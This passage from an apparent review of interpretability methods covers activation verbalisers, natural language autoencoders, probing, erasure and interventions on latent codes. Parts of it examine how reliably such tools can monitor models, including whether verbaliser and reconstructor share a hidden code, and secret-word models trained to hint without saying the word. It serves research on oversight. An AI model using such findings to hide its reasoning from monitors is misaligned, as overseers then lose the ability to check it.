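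*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from earlier studies of verbalisers. Two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama and Ministral, each served as both target and verbaliser. With Llama, a verbaliser trained to read activations answered 64% of the questions correctly, and the ordinary model scored the same from the original text alone. With Ministral, the ordinary model did better from the text, at 68% against the trained verbaliser's 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a network to rebuild the text from the activations. On most tasks, answers based on the rebuilt text were as accurate as the trained verbaliser's.

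The tie makes sense because the activations depend only on the text and the target's weights. A verbaliser with the same weights can infer from the text most of what the target would. To show that a verbaliser reads the target's knowledge, a test must use facts stored in the target's weights but not in the verbaliser's.

Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods. When the facts fitted the stereotypes that the names suggest, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on them, the verbaliser was right 3% of the time. Its answers still fitted the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When the countries and foods were also invented, accuracy was zero. This last result is weaker evidence, since a verbaliser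 is unlikely to produce an invented word it has never encountered, even if the activations contain the fact.

In the reverse test, the verbaliser was taught the invented facts but the target was not. Depending on the question and the method, the verbaliser gave the invented answers 12% to 50% of the time. These answers can only have come from the verbaliser itself. The experiments cover relatively small models and mostly short factual questions, so they don't show that every verbaliser behaves this way.

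### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a verbaliser that needs no questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from this text alone. Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, so descriptions are judged during training by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from them.

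Before this joint training, both copies learn from another language model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During joint training, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small reconstruction error. A penalty for straying too far from its initial style helps keep the text readable. The score, called explained variance, is the R² of the reconstruction, so always predicting the mean activation scores 0. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training.

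In such a system the text is the latent code, the verbaliser is the encoder and the reconstructor is the original decoder. An ordinary readout has to work with whatever a frozen code contains. Here the target model is frozen, but training adapts the text and the reconstructor to each other. If the verbaliser named the same king whenever a passage concerned a certain dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty. The claim that the passage mentions this king would then improve the reconstruction even if the passage never mentioned him.

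The score also needs a better baseline than the mean activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for the model Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description. It reached an explained variance of 0.64. A variant of the autoencoder that received activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard version. A high score can therefore come largely from quoting the input.

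### Picking out an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation. They imagine a description containing two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only to the extent that it changed the reconstructed activation.

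*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this difference on one published autoencoder. The judge was the autoencoder's own reconstructor, which had an advantage over a human reader because its reconstructions were compared with the true activation. For each of 40 conversations, the judge compared the right description with descriptions of activations from eight other conversations, and it preferred the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent copies of the right description with one false claim, it preferred the right one only 60.2% of the time, in a sample of 35. With a reported standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

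The result is less precise than the contrast suggests, because Denamganaï assumed that the autoencoder's own description was true and made the rival description by inserting something absent from the conversation. The autoencoder's descriptions often contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions. The test also covered only claims that can be checked against the conversation, so it doesn't show how well the method works on claims about what the model is planning or believes. Those claims matter most for oversight and are the hardest to check.

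Denamganaï also asked an unrelated model to paraphrase the descriptions. Paraphrasing moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting another activation's description did, so the verbaliser and reconstructor do not rely on a secret code in the exact wording. They could still share a convention about content, because a paraphrase would keep the name of a falsely mentioned king.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report false claims of this kind themselves. The descriptions usually get the theme right and the details wrong. Šekrst and Geld recount that the developers also removed single claims about the input and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was noisy. The rate of false claims did not fall during training.

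Longer training doesn't reliably help with other aims either. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for 500 steps and tested their descriptions. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction crowded out details useful to a reader. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague, because vague claims are seldom false.

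### The case for the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and advise looking for recurring themes, which tend to be more reliable than single claims. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The researchers also gave the method to AI agents investigating why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In both cases the descriptions were useful for investigation, even if many of their details are wrong.

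More direct evidence comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. Researchers then apply a verbaliser trained on the original model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of text positions in twelve such models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues instead described the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

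A verbaliser can't copy a word that isn't in the text, but it might guess the word from the model's hints. Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the successes in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, because the descriptions revealed the word most often at the start of the model's reply, before the reply contained any hints.

They also addressed the objection that descriptions add nothing to the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, either from the text or from descriptions of Qwen's activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, found more of this information in the text than Qwen did, so the information was there, but the descriptions put it in a form that Qwen could use. Some of the gain may come from the verbaliser's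 training on summaries by a stronger model, which could have taught it to mention such facts. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary from the text, without any activations, would show how much of the gain comes from that training.

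## Testing whether the system uses what the readout finds

A readout can be right about every cup, with no help from its prior, and still recover something that plays no part in what the system does. Take a code with two independent components, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

z = (a, b),  D(z) = 3a + 0 × b.

Here a is the height of a cup, b is the shade of its glaze, and the original decoder D estimates how much packing material the cup needs. The readout R(z) = b recovers the shade with r = 0, so the code retains it. But the system doesn't use the shade, because D would give the same estimates if we replaced all the shades with random numbers.

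Training doesn't necessarily remove such leftovers. If D gives b a weight of zero, errors in D's output don't change the encoder weights that produce b, and even random weights preserve much of the input. This may have happened in the robot experiment, where a trace of the left arm's position stayed readable under cross-modality prediction although the decoder's pictures never showed that arm.

A system can also use information that the readout misses. In the earlier code, which marks tall cups by equal signs and short ones by opposite signs, a linear readout misses the height, but a decoder with a hidden layer can use it.

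*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both kinds of mismatch between what readouts can recover and what a network uses. It studies a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes. The network keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and a summary vector, from which it takes its answer. Huang and Chang ran it on a picture with two shapes, A and B, and on a copy without B, then copied the vector for A from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2. Since both pictures contain A, its vector must have carried something about the total, yet linear readouts recovered the count only poorly from such vectors. In the last layers, the readouts were over 90% accurate, but copying the vectors did not change the answer. Presumably the summary vector already held the information needed for the answer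 by then, so the network no longer used the count in the shapes' vectors.

The readouts in the middle layers may have done poorly simply because each had only about 750 training examples for vectors with 768 components. The vectors may also hold something vaguer than a count. When Huang and Chang copied one shape's vector from a three-shape picture into a one-shape picture, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3.

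### Evidence from language models

The best-known experiments date from 2020 and used networks that are small by today's standards. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so knowing the tense couldn't help. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on as many ordinary pairs. They then tested whether readouts could tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing is right half the time. For one encoder, the readouts were 82.8% accurate after the past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after the ordinary training. Across four encoders and three grammatical properties, the two accuracies never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points.

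Most of this information came from ready-made word vectors. When the encoder started with random ones, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. The tense labels agreed with the standard ones for only 89% of sentences, so the training set probably included some present-tense verbs by mistake. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues scattered the letter c at random, and readouts detected it well above chance although it was useless for the task. Encoders with fewer components solved the task equally well but kept less of this useless information, so a narrow bottleneck seems to help remove it. A property that the task doesn't need could still affect a trained network's behavior.

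Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They erased a property from BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words from them. Their method starts with a linear readout for the property, such as the part of speech. The readout's weights form a direction w, which the researchers remove from the vector:

z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w.

Erasing the directions a readout uses makes that readout fail, but a new one may succeed with other directions. The researchers therefore kept training new readouts and erasing the directions they used, until no linear readout beat guessing the most common class by more than a percentage point. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it had to predict in this test, and it got 94% of them right before any directions were removed.

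| Erased property | Readout accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right after erasure (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

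The start of a phrase was easy to read out, but BERT did just as well without it. Across six properties, readout accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the damage from erasure, though six are too few to establish much. The result for phrases depends on the task. When BERT had to infer hidden words from context, erasing phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Erasing the part of speech in that setting mainly hurt function words. For example, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

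For grammatical role, the method removed nearly the whole vector, so the drop to 7% is little evidence about whether BERT uses grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with two methods that remove less of the vector. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average vector of all other classes to the average vector of that class. LEACE also removes few directions, and it provably removes all linear information about the property. In each table entry, the first number is the percentage of words BERT got right after erasure, and the number after the slash is the percentage after random removal.

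| Eraser | Grammatical role | Part of speech (45 classes) | Part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, as in 2020 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Random removal did more damage than erasing the property in two of three cases with the old eraser, but in none with the two new, gentle ones. So BERT seems to use grammatical role, but the loss from erasing it is only 15 or 7 points with the new erasers, compared with more than 80 with the old one. Since even the new erasers differ by a factor of two, the drop is a poor measure of how much BERT relies on a property.

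### Editing a latent code

The same test works for any latent code that still has its original decoder. Instead of erasing a source, one can swap in its value from another example. To test the shade, we give each cup the shade of a different cup, z′ = (a, b′), and measure

change = average of ‖D(z′) − D(z)‖².

In the example this is 0. Swapping the heights gives 9 × 2 = 18, because the squared difference between two independent heights averages 2. A random edit needs the same length for a fair comparison. If its direction is random too, on average half of its squared length falls on a, and the change is 9.

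A source in a real code rarely has its own component, so the experimenter first has to find the directions that carry the source, from a readout or from class averages, and then swaps only the part of the code along those directions. The control should match this swap in both the number of directions and the distance the code moves. Elazar and colleagues matched the number of directions, but a random direction may carry so little variance that removing it hardly moves the code.

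The test should also check which parts of the output change. In the robot study, swapping the left end effector's position should move the left arm in the decoder's picture and leave the right arm where it is. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) applies this principle in tools for autoencoders that intervene on the code to measure how its variables affect each other.

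### How an edit can mislead

If the output doesn't change, the edit may have been incomplete. To check, one can train a new and preferably stronger readout on separate data. After Elazar and colleagues erased the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new readouts on the layers above were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The erasure had removed only linearly encoded information, and later layers could rebuild the property from what remained.

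*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) used independent readouts to score edits to how BERT's last layer encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A swap scored 1.00 for completeness, where 1 is perfect, while two erasers scored about 0.3, even though one of them used the same classifiers as the swap. Canby and colleagues suggest that the concept of erasure is at fault. Swapping turns "boy" into "boys", but every English noun is either singular or plural, so the readouts had not been trained on anything like an erased code. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the readouts.

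A complete edit can also fail to change the output because the network has the information elsewhere. In the counting network, readouts recovered the count from the summary vector by the middle layers, but swapping the vector at those layers had no effect. Later layers may have written the count into the vector again.

A large change in the output can be misleading too, if the edit damaged other content. Using the readout's weights to choose what to edit is risky because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, a component with no information about the source can get a large weight by cancelling noise. Suppose z₁ = x + n and z₂ = n, where n has nothing to do with x. The readout x̂ = z₁ − z₂ is perfect. Removing its direction leaves z₁ + z₂ = x + 2n, which still contains x, so repeated projection removes that too and leaves nothing. Mean projection removes only z₁, because tall and short cups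 have the same average z₂. This erases x and leaves n intact for the system to use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a study of truthfulness in a language model, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the features best aligned with the readout's weights need not be the ones the model uses.

When sources are correlated, erasing one can make D appear to use it when it doesn't, an error that is harder to notice. Suppose tall cups tend to be dark, with a correlation of 0.9 between height a and shade b. An eraser that removes every linear trace of the shade has to replace a with a − 0.9b, since a would otherwise still predict the shade. D's output then loses 81% of its variance, even though D gives the shade zero weight.

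Elazar and colleagues controlled for side effects by giving the erased property back as an extra input, retraining the last step and checking whether performance recovered. Here that control would wrongly confirm that D uses the shade, because a retrained decoder can add 0.9b back and recover the height exactly. Fitting the eraser on cups whose height and shade are independent avoids this error.

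Finally, the edited code may be unlike any that the encoder produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping components between natural codes, the ones the encoder does produce, eventually creates such a code unless the natural codes fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural codes fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first component from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

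This is harmless if the decoder doesn't respond to the unnatural part, as with b in the first example. Now suppose the decoder is

D(z) = 3a + max(0, b − 10).

No real cup has a shade near 10, so b still never affects the output. Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that multiply activations by up to 15. Multiplying b by 15 in a cup with b = 1 would raise the output by 5, making it look as if the system uses b, which it never does in normal operation.

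Measuring how far the edited code lies from natural ones can reveal the problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score answers during language-model training, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the mean and allows for correlations between components. It flags edited activations beyond a distance of 2. This limit is too strict for all but the shortest codes, because normally distributed codes with d components typically lie about √d from their mean, which is 8 for 64 components. A limit set so that 95% of unedited codes fall within it would work for codes of any length.

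### What survives on the way to the output

As a model's internal state narrows towards an answer, one might expect unused information to disappear. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested this with three models that answer questions about pictures. They showed each model a scene with three to ten objects, sometimes with added noise, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was there. Linear readouts then had to recover facts about the scene from the model's hidden states or from its logits, the scores it gives to possible next words. They also tried the "yes" and "no" scores that a tool called the tuned lens estimates at every layer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

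| What the readout received | Noise level (r) | Colour of the object asked about (%) | Its size (%) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance level) | 1.00 | 12 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.01 | 85 | 89 | 0.60 |
| Estimated "yes" and "no" scores at every layer | 0.03 | 62 | 81 | 1.13 |
| Final "yes" and "no" scores only | 0.78 | 14 | 56 | 1.78 |
| Top final scores, two per layer of the model | 0.05 | 85 | 81 | 1.27 |
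| Top final scores, 15 per layer of the model | 0.02 | 85 | 87 | 0.84 |
| The same, with only the 20 highest visible for each answer | 0.08 | 48 | 67 | 1.55 |

The two scores that decide the answer contain little other information. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that even these two predict the noise level with high accuracy, but an r of 0.78 means that linear readouts recovered only 22% of its variance. With about 70 scores, the readouts recovered the object's colour as well as they did from the best hidden layer. They also recovered properties that the question hadn't mentioned, such as the size of a "blue cylinder".

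For a model that always gives its top-scoring word, the scores of all words other than "yes" and "no" are like b in the example, since they don't affect which of the two it gives. But someone outside the model can use them. Many commercial services reveal the 20 highest scores, and in the simulation of such a service, readouts beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries. A picture uploaded for one purpose could therefore reveal private details through the scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not edit any internal states, so their results show what information is available at each stage but not whether the model used it to reach its answer.

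### Does the code represent what a readout recovers?

For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, brain activity represents something if it serves to convey information about it to later regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. A successful linear readout shows that the information is present and that a downstream neuron with enough inputs could extract it. Decoding reveals "the products, not the process", so a successful readout only weakly constrains theories of how the brain computes.

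Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose a definition based on recovery alone. A state h represents a signal s if a chosen readout procedure π returns it:

π(h) = s.

A state represents s if the readout π returns s from it, whatever caused the state. This helps with illusions and dreams. When somebody mistakes a rope for a snake, for example, a rope caused their state, but the readout returns "snake". The extent of the set of states that represent s is called the "representation size".

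Onoo and colleagues added noise to the internal features of image and language models, then searched for an input whose features matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they reconstructed images accurately even when the correlation between the original and noisy features was only 0.3. Some language models gave similar results in their lower layers, but GPT-2 did not.

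Redundancy can explain such robustness. Suppose a code stores a standard normal source x in 100 components, half equal to x and half to −x. Adding noise with ten times the variance of x lowers the correlation between the original and noisy codes to about 0.3 for a typical x. But a readout can flip the signs back and average the components, which reduces the noise variance from 10 to 0.1 and recovers x with r = 0.09. *Readout Representation* (ICLR 2026) offers the same explanation and supports it with a simulation of 100 artificial neurons.

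Under this definition, what the code z = (a, b) represents depends on π, so a claim that it represents the shade must specify the readout. If π returns b, the code represents the shade, and so does every other code with the same b. If π is the original decoder, the code represents 3a and not the shade. The only safeguard against trivial readouts is that π must be right about two inputs with different signals, which excludes very few readouts.

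By the functional definition, b represents nothing, because D doesn't use it. But if the shop later adds a program that sorts cups by shade, b becomes a representation without any change to the encoder or the code. In a brain or a large model, nobody knows all the later stages that might use a signal, so it is much easier to show that a signal is a representation than to show that it isn't.

The two positions also give different results for the code that stores height in whether two components have equal or opposite signs. If the decoder uses the product of the components, the code represents height in the functional sense. Under the recovery definition, it represents height for a readout that can multiply but not for a linear one. Editing the code can establish the functional claim without a readout. If the decoder uses the product, reversing one of the two signs should make it treat a tall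 cup as a short one.
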